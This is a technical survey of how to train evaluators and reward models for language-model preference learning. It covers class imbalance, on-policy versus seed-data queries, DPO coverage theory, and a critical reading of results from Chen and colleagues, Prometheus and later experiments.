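Another option is to keep sampling until one response wins. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Prometheus* to choose between two responses with their evaluator, which scores one response at a time from 1 to 5. In the good-or-bad example, 27% of attempts would produce a winner with the seed proportions, compared with 63% with equal proportions. The skew more than doubles the number of attempts needed, but in both cases the winner would be the response with the stronger evidence nine times in ten.

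Developers with access to the evaluator's probabilities can avoid most ties without sampling if they use the mean of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the most probable score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods on RewardBench in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. On a nine-point scale, the most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. In those ties, the mean favoured the right response 72% and 69% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

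Using the mean works less well if the evaluator explains its verdict before giving a score, because the explanation concentrates the probability on fewer scores. Llama's overall accuracy with the mean was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. Chen and colleagues' evaluator writes a justification first, so the mean might help it less.

A finer scale does not reliably reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues used a 99-point scale instead of a nine-point one, GPT-4o's tie rate rose slightly, to 20%. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it tied 66.5% of pairs, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores.

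Asking for a direct comparison helped much more. On 7,000 pairs, it cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%. These figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. Ties were not the only problem with the separate scores. In the main experiment, when GPT-5 gave two responses different scores, it agreed with the reference about the better one only 67.6% of the time. Because GPT-5 was a general-purpose judge, not one trained on skewed seed data, the experiment shows how much ties matter but not how many come from class imbalance.

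### Imbalance in pairs

An evaluator that compares two responses has to answer "first" or "second". If the first response won 90% of the training pairs, the evaluator could do well by favouring the first response. This is easy to fix by swapping the order in some pairs so that each answer is correct exactly half the time. Li and colleagues swap the order at random in half of their pairs. A Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't need this, since its loss is the same whichever response comes first.

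But swapping cannot fix other imbalances, such as in the gap in quality between the two responses. If nearly every pair sets an excellent response against a terrible one, the evaluator gets little practice with close decisions. Li and colleagues chose 30,000 pairs with about equal numbers of large and small gaps and about equal numbers from each of seven source datasets, giving priority to complex tasks. When they chose pairs at random instead, accuracy on their benchmark fell from 71.9% to 67.2%. The random pairs also came from simpler tasks, though, so the lack of balance may not explain the whole drop.

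Topics can be imbalanced too. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* for preferences that depend on d weighted features of a response. When all the comparisons come from one person, the upper bound on the loss from acting on the estimated preferences is proportional to √(d/λ), where λ measures how much information the data contain about the least-covered feature or combination of features. If the data contain 1,000 units of information about accuracy but only 10 about tone, λ is 10. Another 1,000 units about accuracy would leave the bound unchanged, but 30 more about tone would halve it. With data this uneven, a comparison chosen to cover the gap can be worth up to d ordinary ones.

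An imbalance in who wrote the winning responses may be the hardest to notice. If people wrote every winner and a model wrote every loser, an evaluator could learn to recognise human writing instead of quality. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, demonstrate a similar mistake in simple grid worlds. In some tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal, and the water ripples until the agent stops. When the agents in the training data go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, and a reward model can learn to reward stopping anywhere. They ran each experiment with five random seeds, and how well a method did depended mostly on how many of those runs learned the wrong goal.

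Developers can add pairs in which both responses come from the same source. If the policy wrote both, the evaluator cannot use authorship to pick the winner, though it might still use length or tone. Swapping the order of the responses would not help, because the misleading feature moves with the winner.

### What balancing costs

The simplest remedy is to discard examples with common scores. Chen and colleagues needed about 3,000 queries to find 200 balanced training examples. If they had known roughly how good each seed response was, they could have queried equal numbers of responses at each level and needed only 500 queries, 200 for training and 300 for validation. But most instruction datasets don't include quality ratings.

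Yuan and colleagues discarded less data, removing only some of the examples with the most common score, which left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for evaluation. This reduced the skew without making the scores equally common.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses a different filter to build the judging data for its self-rewarding baseline. A Llama 3 model scored the chosen and rejected responses in preference pairs, and the researchers kept the two scored examples only if the chosen response scored higher. This removes ties within a pair, but some scores can still be far more common than others across the dataset.

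Reweighting keeps all the examples and makes errors on the rare ones count more in training. With 2,700 good responses and 300 bad ones, each bad response would count nine times as much as a good one. But the 300 bad responses contain no more information than before, and a wrong label on one of them now has nine times the effect. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 3,000 weighted labels are about as precise as 1,080 equally weighted ones. Discarding good responses to balance the classes would leave 600, so reweighting wastes less data.

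A developer can also train on the skewed data and correct the probabilities afterwards. In the example, dividing the evaluator's odds by 9 changes 3 to 1 into 1 to 3, which is right for a policy whose responses are half good. This requires the evaluator's probabilities and an estimate of what fraction of the policy's responses are good. The expert could estimate that fraction by judging 100 random responses, with a standard error of about five percentage points. The correction can break ties caused by rounding, but it doesn't teach the evaluator anything about bad responses, and it assumes that bad responses look the same in both sources.

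The most thorough approach is to generate examples for each score. To train their evaluator, Prometheus, Kim, Shin and colleagues had GPT-4 write five responses to each of 20,000 instructions, one intended to earn each score from 1 to 5, along with written feedback. This gave them 20,000 examples per score. They also tried to keep lengths similar across scores so that Prometheus could not infer the score from length.

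The drawback is that each label records the score GPT-4 was prompted to write for, and a response written to deserve a 2 might deserve a 3. When GPT-4 later scored responses produced in the same way, its scores correlated with the intended ones at only about 0.74. The 13-billion-parameter version of Prometheus reached 0.86, presumably in part because it had learned what GPT-4 writes when prompted for each score.

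Generating responses by score can fix class imbalance, but it can also create a new distribution shift, because deliberately bad responses may differ from the mistakes a policy makes naturally. On three test sets of responses from ordinary chat models, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of only about 0.47 with GPT-4's. Kim, Shin and colleagues suggest that the instructions in these tests were shorter and less detailed than those in the training data. The evaluator was still useful, since its scores had a correlation of 0.90 with human judges' scores on 45 items from two of these sets and their own data.

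### Why a middling policy gives more varied scores

The policy's own responses can provide a wider range of scores without anyone having to write bad answers on purpose. If each response has a probability p of being good, and the policy writes four independently, the chance that they include at least one good and one bad response is 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. Four examples show how it changes with the strength of the policy:

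| Share of responses that are good | Chance that four include both good and bad |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 4% |

A very weak policy gives the expert almost nothing but failures, so scores bunch at the bottom of the scale. A very strong one gives almost nothing but successes, so they bunch at the top again. To account for this, Li and colleagues have five models of different abilities respond to each prompt, and they drop prompts for which every response is fully correct or none is. Using several models widens the range of quality, but most of the responses then come from models other than the policy.

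Chen and colleagues' starting policy answered some prompts well but was unreliable on others. The expert's scores for its responses were more evenly spread than the seed scores, so the researchers could use all the queried examples, except those held out for validation, without balancing them first. The scores were still uneven, so they also tried training on equal numbers of each score. As a policy improves, its scores can bunch at the top again.

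A wide spread of scores across the dataset doesn't guarantee useful pairs. A policy that always succeeds on half of its prompts and always fails on the rest would produce perfectly balanced scores, yet no prompt would have both a good and a bad response. An evaluator could learn to score such data just by recognising difficult prompts. In Landesberg's data, only 19% of the variation in the reference scores was between responses to the same prompt, and the rest was between prompts. A developer checking whether on-policy queries have fixed the imbalance should therefore look at how much scores vary within each prompt as well as across the dataset.

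## What happened when the queries were moved to the policy's own responses?

Chen and colleagues proposed on-policy queries to remedy both distribution shift and class imbalance. They tested this by building evaluators in several ways, training policies with them, and comparing the policies on public benchmarks. Using 1,700 random on-policy queries raised the policy's score by about one percentage point on two of the three main tests. The comparison with seed data is harder to interpret because the two evaluators differed in much more than the source of the responses.

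### From 1,700 queries to 15,000 pairs

Each on-policy run follows the process in the ice example, from fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on seed data to one round of DPO. In the basic version, Chen and colleagues randomly pick which responses GPT scores. With 1,700 queries, they train the evaluator on 1,500 of the judgements and use the other 200 to choose its best checkpoint. They drop responses for which the evaluator fails to produce a usable score, so the largest pool, with 16,800 prompts, yields about 15,000 preference pairs, or nearly nine per query.

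The pool comes from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, many of which have a short answer, such as a category or a name. Its prompts are quite unlike the seed prompts, which come from OpenAssistant's open-ended conversations.

### Results at four budgets

The three main tests come from two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval2, a strong model compares the policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is how often the policy wins. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, given either after five solved examples (5-shot) or without any (0-shot). On average, the starting policies scored 3.15% on AlpacaEval2, 43.11% on 5-shot MMLU and 42.46% on 0-shot MMLU.

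The table gives the change from those scores in percentage points. The plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations over nine runs, since Chen and colleagues trained three starting policies that differed only in random seed and ran DPO three times on each. The last row is for an evaluator trained on seed data.

| Responses judged | Queries | Training examples | AlpacaEval2 | MMLU 5-shot | MMLU 0-shot |
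|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | 400 | 200 | +0.61 ± 0.53 | −0.83 ± 0.39 | +0.19 ± 0.34 |
| Policy's own | 1,200 | 1,000 | +1.42 ± 0.50 | +0.62 ± 0.56 | +0.35 ± 0.76 |
| Policy's own | 1,700 | 1,500 | +1.18 ± 0.57 | +1.00 ± 0.25 | +0.10 ± 0.81 |
| Policy's own | 4,800 | 4,500 | +0.86 ± 0.77 | +1.20 ± 0.60 | −0.23 ± 1.73 |
| Seed data | 3,000 | 200 | +0.84 ± 0.50 | +0.02 ± 0.20 | +0.66 ± 0.20 |

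With 1,700 queries, the gains on AlpacaEval2 and 5-shot MMLU are large compared with their spread. The AlpacaEval2 score rises by more than a third, from 3.15% to 4.33%, but is still very low. On 0-shot MMLU, no query budget produced a gain clearly different from zero.

The random seed used to fine-tune the starting policy mattered more than any of these budgets. On 5-shot MMLU, the starting policies had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, while the largest gain in the table is 1.2. Chen and colleagues found that the weakest starting policies improved most, which they think is because the method adds no new knowledge and only brings out abilities the model already has. With only three starting policies, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

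### A more accurate evaluator did not always help

As the budget grew from 1,200 to 4,800 queries, the gain on AlpacaEval2 fell from 1.42 to 0.86 points, and the gain on 0-shot MMLU became a small loss. Only 5-shot MMLU kept improving, although the evaluator's accuracy on held-out judgements rose throughout. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that noise in a weak evaluator keeps the policy from fitting the evaluator's preferences too closely, so a better evaluator can lead to over-optimisation.

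The 0.56-point drop on AlpacaEval2 may not be real, since it is smaller than the standard deviation at 4,800 queries. Two variants with active query selection also gained less on this test with 4,800 queries than with 1,700, but they used the same three starting policies, so their results are not independent confirmation.

If the decline is real, distribution shift between the test and the evaluator's later work probably did not cause it, because the held-out judgements were also of the starting policy's responses. A better explanation might be that overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well an evaluator ranks responses to the same prompt, as in Landesberg's data.

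Newer models provide stronger evidence that accuracy can mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of human-written stories labelled by a 32-billion-parameter judge. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the large judge on held-out stories more often than judges that answered immediately. But when the judges labelled a policy's own stories during online DPO, those that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the large judge in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate experiment, a half-trained reasoning judge sometimes led to a better policy than its more accurate final version.

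The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the result does not show that reasoning itself is harmful. The fixed test used human-written stories, unlike Chen and colleagues' validation set, so distribution shift could explain why the test predicted so little. Either way, a developer with the resources should choose between evaluators by training a policy with each.

### Is it better to spend the queries on pairs directly?

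When Chen and colleagues turned the expert's scores on 1,700 queries directly into preference pairs, the policy improved by less than 0.1 points. It improved by more than 1 point on AlpacaEval2 and 5-shot MMLU when they instead used those queries to train an evaluator, which then labelled about 15,000 pairs. They conclude that a developer with few queries should use them to train an evaluator.

Part of the difference may come from the amount of training. A pair needs two scored responses to the same prompt, so 1,700 queries can supply pairs for at most 850 prompts. The researchers used batches of 32 pairs, with three epochs (passes through the data) for smaller datasets and two for the largest. One pair from each of 850 prompts would give about 80 updates, while 15,000 pairs give about 940. At their low learning rate, 80 updates might not have changed the policy much even if every label was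 correct.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, compared the two strategies on Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. Their evaluator was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They trained it on 500 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and had it label 50,000 more for DPO. For four of the five models, an automated judge preferred the resulting policy to one trained directly on the 500 pairs. The margin was widest for the largest model, Qwen 3 14B, where the probe-based policy won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%, and narrowest for Gemma 3 4B, where it won 38.0% and lost 37.6%. The remaining comparisons were ties. The smallest model did slightly worse with the probe.

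Direct training needed at most 1,000 labels to overtake the probe for Gemma, and at most 2,500 for the other models. For most of the models, then, training an evaluator on 500 labels worked as well as training directly on between 1,000 and 2,500.

But Galatolo and Beloucif also trained policies on randomly labelled pairs. With DPO on the same dataset, policies trained on the probe's labels did better than these by only 3 to 7 percentage points for four models, and worse by about 3 points for the smallest. Much of the benefit may therefore come from more training, whatever the labels. Running the Llama-2 experiment with random labels would help show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator's judgements. The responses in HH-RLHF came from other models, so this experiment supports training an evaluator but does not show whose responses it should learn from.

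A third comparison also favours using an evaluator. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on simulated human choices between its own responses. When they updated the policy directly from these choices, their best result was not competitive with their online method that trained a reward model alongside the policy.

### Queries on seed data

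For the off-policy comparison, Chen and colleagues adapted the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues. They trained an evaluator on the 200 balanced examples from their roughly 3,000 seed queries. This evaluator then labelled the policy's responses to the new prompts, so the policy trained on its own responses in both cases.

Random on-policy sampling used 1,700 queries, 43% fewer than the seed data. It raised scores more than the seed data did on AlpacaEval2, by 0.34 points, and on 5-shot MMLU, by 0.98 points. The seed data did better on 0-shot MMLU, by 0.56 points. Only the difference on 5-shot MMLU is clearly larger than the spread between runs.

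The paper's comparison table makes the case for on-policy queries look stronger because it shows a variant that selects queries actively instead of at random. The caption labels this variant coresetEFT, which selects queries using both prompts and responses, but the gains of 1.33, 1.26 and 0.54 points match those listed elsewhere for coresetIFT, which uses only the prompts. Even in this table, the seed data have the larger gain on 0-shot MMLU, although Chen and colleagues call seed queries strictly worse when the seed scores are unknown.

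If a developer roughly knows the seed scores beforehand, the seed method needs only 500 queries. The fairest comparison is then with the smallest on-policy budget, 400 queries. The seed method scores higher on all three tests, by 0.23 points on AlpacaEval2, 0.85 on 5-shot MMLU and 0.47 on 0-shot MMLU. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this advantage.

This is also the only comparison in the table in which both evaluators were trained on the same number of examples, 200. When the on-policy training set grew from 200 to 1,500 examples, the result on 5-shot MMLU improved by 1.83 points. That is almost twice the on-policy lead over the seed data at 1,700 queries, so training set size could explain the entire lead.

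A larger training set still benefits a developer. On-policy sampling turned 88% of its 1,700 queries into training examples, while the seed method used only about 7% of its 3,000. But much of that loss came from discarding common scores, and the comparison does not include an evaluator trained on all the seed scores, with or without reweighting to correct the skew.

### A large loss on one harder test

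BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, provides the best evidence for on-policy queries. Chen and colleagues added it because its tasks are less related to the prompt pool. They tested each policy with and without chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Evaluator's training data | With chain of thought | Without chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
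| 200 balanced seed examples | +0.17 | −5.71 |
| 200 random on-policy examples | −0.17 | +1.27 |
| 1,500 random on-policy examples | +0.62 | +0.53 |

Without chain of thought, the two evaluators trained on 200 examples differ by almost seven points, which training-set size cannot explain. This difference is far larger than any on the other tests.

However, the table does not give the spread between runs, and this test seems volatile. The evaluator with 1,500 on-policy examples gained less than the one with 200. With chain of thought, the two small evaluators barely differ, so the policy may have changed how it formats an immediate answer without becoming much worse at the tasks.

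### Seed responses as automatic winners

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, uses seed data without any expert queries. It pairs each human-written response with one from the policy and always marks the human's as better. The original SPIN experiments used 50,000 examples. Chen and colleagues tried the method with their 3,000 examples and compared it with two alternatives that used the evaluator trained on seed scores. In one, the human response was still preferred, but the evaluator chose the policy's worst response as the rejected one. In the other, the evaluator chose both the preferred and rejected responses from the policy's responses. All three methods used only the seed prompts.

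| Test | SPIN | Human winner, evaluator picks loser | Evaluator picks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU 0-shot | −0.61 | −0.58 | +0.06 |
| MMLU 5-shot | −1.72 | −1.85 | −0.13 |
| BBH, chain of thought | −1.39 | −1.38 | +0.29 |
| BBH, no chain of thought | −14.90 | −17.69 | −1.58 |

Both methods that automatically treated the human response as the winner did worse on every test. Chen and colleagues put the average gap at more than 6%, but the figures in the table average out to gaps of 4.3 and 5.0 points, and both shrink to about 1.3 points without the last row. They suspect overfitting, since the policy had few winning responses to learn from. It had also already trained on many of them during fine-tuning.

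This experiment compares sources of training pairs for the policy, so it cannot show which responses the expert should judge. But the results in its last column may reflect distribution shift. The policy lost 1.58 points on BBH without chain of thought when the seed-trained evaluator labelled its responses to seed prompts, and 5.71 points when the evaluator labelled its responses to the new prompts. The policy wrote the responses in both cases, so the unfamiliar prompts may have caused much of the larger loss. The longer training on the larger pool is another possible cause.

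### Four differences at once

The evaluator trained on seed data and the on-policy evaluator with 1,700 queries differ in four ways:

- The seed evaluator learned from OpenAssistant prompts, the other from Super-Natural Instructions.
- People wrote the seed responses, and the policy wrote the others.
- The seed evaluator saw equal numbers of each score, while the on-policy scores were left as they were.
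- The seed evaluator had 200 training examples, the other 1,500.

Anyone with different data needs to know the effect of each difference between these two procedures, although a developer choosing between the complete procedures does not. A team whose seed prompts already match its pool, for example, would gain nothing from the change in prompts.

Chen and colleagues also reduced the 1,500 on-policy examples to 200, with equal numbers of each score, to match the seed evaluator's data in size and balance. They then varied the number of prompts that the evaluator labelled. With all 1,500 examples, labelling more prompts had improved 5-shot MMLU and lowered the BBH scores. With the balanced 200, the trends on 5-shot MMLU and on BBH without chain of thought reversed. The changes were steadier but mostly small, except on BBH without chain of thought. The researchers could not explain the reversal.

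Once size and balance match, the on-policy advantage seems to persist on BBH without chain of thought but not on 5-shot MMLU. The variant does not isolate the effect of balance, because balancing also removed 1,300 examples.

Chen and colleagues judge their evaluators by the policies they produce and do not compare the evaluators' accuracy directly. They could have tested the seed-trained evaluator on the 200 held-out judgements of the policy's responses, which already existed and so required no further queries. This would have shown how much worse the seed evaluator was at scoring such responses.

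### Two missing controls

The experiment would need two more evaluators to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the responses. For the first, the policy would answer the seed prompts and the expert would score its answers. This evaluator would differ from the seed evaluator only in who wrote the responses, so if it led to better policies, the policy's own responses would be the reason. The prompts should come from a part of OpenAssistant that the policy has not trained on, since otherwise it might partly reproduce human responses it has memorised.

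For the second, the responses to the new prompts would come from a source other than the policy. The reference answers in Super-Natural Instructions would be a poor choice, because most would presumably score highly and the class imbalance would return. Another model of about the same ability as the policy would be better, since its responses should have a similar mix of scores. If the resulting evaluator worked as well as the on-policy one, queries would not need to be on-policy, and developers could collect judgements once for a set of prompts and reuse them for several policies.

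Both evaluators would need 1,500 training examples with the same mix of scores as the on-policy set. Ideally, each would also have the same three starting policies, so that they could be compared policy by policy. At 1,700 queries each, the two controls would use 3,400 queries, fewer than the largest budget in the paper.

### Experiments on newer models

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use newer models available at the time, such as Llama 3 8B. Later experiments on stronger models each test part of their claim.

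*Chasing the Tail* (2025) comes closest to the second control. It used two sets of response pairs, one written by the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and the other by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Each set had one pair per training prompt, and GPT-4.1 marked the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on each set and used it to train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy's win rate was 26.8% with the reward model trained on its own responses and 22.4% with the one trained on Gemini's. Its scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, were 0.304 and 0.280, respectively.

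The prompts and the expert were the same, so neither can explain the result. But the policy and Gemini also differed greatly in ability. Two excellent Gemini answers might differ only in details, and comparing them would teach an evaluator little about a small base model's mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that better responses can make worse training data for an evaluator. It does not show that the responses must come from the policy itself, since another model as weak as the policy might have worked equally well.

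Training on both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score at 0.303. The researchers suspect that the evaluator learned from Gemini's responses to reward superficial features that the judge also rewards. This is plausible because GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and judged the final policies.

There is also evidence that the choice of prompts matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of 17 reward models. Performance dropped significantly when a reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the policy's. The reward models' training responses also differed, so prompts were not the only mismatch. The drop was even larger when the reward model and the policy had different base models. A difference in base models cannot have distorted the comparison by Chen and colleagues, because their evaluators and policies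 all started from the same pretrained Llama-2.

Other follow-up work uses on-policy responses without comparing them to alternatives. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), for instance, uses them in every run and varies only the judge and the way of choosing pairs.

The original experiment was also limited to a single round, so all its on-policy queries compared responses from the starting policy. Asghari and colleagues used the same setup as their baseline, with up to 200,000 choices. They matched the baseline's final performance with fewer than 20,000 choices by continuing to query the policy as it changed and picking pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain. Continued querying beat the baseline even without selecting pairs this way. The choices came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it is uncertain whether the saving would be as large with human judges.

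Judgements of the starting policy's responses can remain useful for longer if developers reweight them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model during policy training, giving more weight to old responses that the current policy has become more likely to write. This improved summarization and chat models without new judgements. The weights depend on the probability with which each response was generated, which developers can calculate for the starting policy's own responses but not for human-written seed responses.

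## What does theory say about sampling from the current policy?

Chen and colleagues stopped after one round, but the main theoretical argument for on-policy sampling is about several rounds. It depends on *coverage*, which measures how well the sampled responses represent those the target policy would give. The target policy is the one training would reach if the expert's preferences were fully known. It has the highest reward after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

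### A good answer that the policy rarely writes

Suppose the ice prompt has only two possible responses, one clear and one technical, and the starting policy writes the clear one once in 1,000 attempts. The expert prefers the clear response in two comparisons out of three, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the target policy multiplies the odds of the clear response by e^(0.69/0.1), or about 1,000, so it writes the two responses about equally often.

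The policy learns from a comparison here only if the pair contains one response of each kind. This is true of 0.2% of the starting policy's pairs and 50% of the target's. The target's pairs are useful 250 times as often, so the starting policy's coverage coefficient is 250. A high coefficient means poor coverage, and the best value is 1, when the policy's samples are as informative as the target's.

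Kim and colleagues extend this idea to responses with many features. Their coefficient is the smallest number C such that, for every weighted combination of features, the variance under the target is at most C times the variance under the sampling policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure, the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any response. In the example, that ratio is 0.5/0.001, or 500.

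### How each round makes the next one more informative

In each round of the on-policy loop that Kim and colleagues analyse, the expert labels n new pairs. DPO then finds the policy that best fits this batch alone, always with the starting policy as the reference. Each policy has one weight per feature, and its distance from the target policy is the distance between the two policies' weights. The ice example has one weight, the change in the log odds of the clear response, so the starting policy is 6.9 from the target.

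Let r be the current distance and C(r) the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within that distance of the target. C(r) is 1 at a distance of zero and can never exceed e^(2r). Kim and colleagues show that, with high probability, the next distance satisfies

(next distance)² ≤ A · C(r) / n

where A collects the terms that hardly change between rounds. A policy closer to the target has a lower C(r), so the next batch leaves a smaller error even if it is no larger.

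In the ice example, C(r) = (e^r + 2 + e^(−r)) / 4. Suppose the batches are large enough to make A/n equal to 0.036, and each update ends as far short of the target as the formula permits:

| | Distance from target | Chance of writing the clear response | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.9 | 0.1% | 250 |
| After round 1 | 3.0 | 4.7% | 5.5 |
| After round 2 | 0.45 | 39% | 1.05 |
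| After round 3 | 0.19 | 45% | 1.01 |

By the same formula, three batches from the starting policy would together reduce the distance only to 1.7, and reaching 0.19 would take about 240 such batches. However, on-policy training stops improving near 0.19, because coverage is already almost perfect and only a larger batch can reduce the remaining noise.

### The two bounds

Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any learner that has only n labelled pairs from the starting policy. On the hardest problems, whatever the learner does with the labels, its expected distance from the target is at least of the order of

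√( d · C(R) / n )

where d is the number of features and R is an upper limit on the starting distance. Getting within a distance ε of the target therefore takes at least about C(R)/ε² labels.

If the responses come from another source, such as seed data, that source's coverage coefficient replaces C(R). The bound therefore doesn't imply that seed data are worse than the policy's first batch. People who often write the clear explanation would cover the target much better than a policy that almost never writes it.

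For on-policy DPO, Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound. After K rounds with n labels each, the squared distance from the target is at most the larger of

e² · ξ / β² and R² · η^(2K), where ξ = 52 · e^(4βR) · d · ln(9βRKn/δ) / (λη²n)

β is the same as in the DPO loss. The other new symbols are as follows:

- η is a number between 0 and 1, the factor by which the distance shrinks in each round. A smaller η requires a larger batch.
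- λ is the smallest variance, under the target policy, of any weighted combination of features whose squared weights add up to 1.
- δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails.

The guarantee holds if ξ is at most about 1/C(R), so n must be at least proportional to C(R). Neither term of the bound contains C(R), so poor coverage makes the process harder to start but does not limit its final accuracy. If β is about 1/R, reaching a distance ε takes about ln(R/ε) rounds, each with a batch of R²/ε² or C(R) labels, whichever is larger.

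This example assumes a coverage coefficient of 1,000, a radius R of 5 and a target error ε of 0.1, and ignores constants, the number of features and the logarithmic factors in the batch size. The offline learner needs 1,000/0.01, or 100,000, labels. The on-policy learner needs 25/0.01, or 2,500, labels per round for about four rounds, since ln(50) is about 3.9, which makes 10,000 labels in total.

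Only the scaling in this example is meaningful. When β = 1/R, the constants 52 · e^(4βR) alone come to about 2,800, so the formula can't be used to plan a query budget.

Kim and colleagues describe the separation as exponential, because coverage is multiplied by 1/ε² offline but only by a logarithm on-policy. But the on-policy total also contains R²/ε², so high precision requires a lot of data either way. On-policy sampling reduces the data needed by a factor of roughly C(R)/R² divided by the number of rounds, which is 1,000/25/4 = 10 in the example. If the coverage coefficient were 25 instead of 1,000, the formulas would show no reduction.

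The batches need not be the same size. If coverage worsens faster than the square of the distance, the learner can use a large first batch, smaller ones in the middle and a large final one. The total is then roughly C(R) + R²/ε², or 3,500 labels in the example. Kim and colleagues suggest that it may be worth collecting more labels early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

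Kim and colleagues' proofs, including the one that shows improvement over rounds, assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Ye and colleagues' guarantee for fixed datasets does not need this assumption but still depends on coverage, so the difficulty of learning offline does not come from the formula alone.

They also assume a linear softmax policy, which has fixed features. A response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of its features, rescaled so that all probabilities add up to 1. If no choice of weights gives the target exactly, an extra error remains. With this kind of policy, DPO's loss has a single lowest point that standard methods can find. Training a real language model changes the features too, and then there is no such guarantee. A more flexible policy could also match the target closely on average and still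 almost never produce one important response, so a smaller average error would not always mean better coverage.

The expert must also be exact, because the policy converges to the expert's preferences, including any bias. The same would happen if a developer with a small query budget let an evaluator label the 10,000 pairs. More rounds would bring the policy closer to the evaluator's preferences but could not correct the evaluator's mistakes.

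The hardest requirement to meet may be the size of the first batch. Because probability ratios between real models are enormous, Ye and colleagues conclude that coverage coefficients probably become extremely large for long responses. Kim and colleagues' coefficient compares the responses' features, so it can be far smaller than those ratios. But they do not measure it for a language model, so it is unclear whether a realistic first batch would be large enough.

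### Does it work on language models?

Kim and colleagues first tested on-policy DPO on summarizing Reddit posts. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two summaries of each post, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model acted as the expert. The on-policy version ran five such rounds, while the offline version made five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version improved far more. The offline version levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

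They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat prompts, again with a reward model as the expert. The table shows AlpacaEval2 win rates, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers, and scores on two other benchmarks.

| Policy | AlpacaEval2 | ARC (science questions) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 31.97 | 62.54 | 52.46 |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.26 | 65.61 | 57.16 |
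| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.83 | 63.48 | 53.62 |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.16 | 64.16 | 54.87 |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.44 | 64.51 | 55.54 |

On-policy DPO scored about four points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval2, but offline DPO scored higher on ARC and TruthfulQA. The table doesn't show how much scores varied between runs.

Neither experiment tests the theorem's main claim that on-policy sampling needs fewer labels. The summarization runs had the same number of passes, but the on-policy version received new labels in every round, so it had five times as many in total. A fairer test would give the offline version the same number of labels, all on the starting policy's responses.

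### Benefits that need no new judgements

Part of the advantage of on-policy training may not require any further queries. Song and colleagues show this with an example that has three possible responses. The starting policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The expert is indifferent between A and B, and the starting policy is already the best one. But no label covers C, and the DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other. A policy that writes A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time therefore has the same loss, even if C is nonsense.

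The penalty for drift is infinite here because the reference policy gives C zero probability. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the penalty would be finite but could still be huge. Offline DPO doesn't detect the drift because it measures drift only on responses in the dataset. Classical RLHF measures it on the policy's own responses, so it would sample C and apply the penalty.

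Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO needs data that cover every policy it might produce. Classical RLHF needs coverage only of policies whose KL divergence from the starting policy is within a limit. If the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, that limit is 2R′/β, or 20 when R′ is 1 and β is 0.1. In both cases, the bound on the policy's shortfall is proportional to the coverage coefficient times the square root of the average squared reward error on the starting policy's responses.

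The paper's version of classical RLHF trains its evaluator once, on a fixed dataset. The result therefore supports training on the policy's own samples, but it gives no support for asking the expert to judge them. The paper also introduces HyPO, which adds to offline DPO a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, measured on fresh, unlabelled responses from the policy being trained. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO used the same expert labels as DPO but raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence between the trained and starting policies from 69 to 49.

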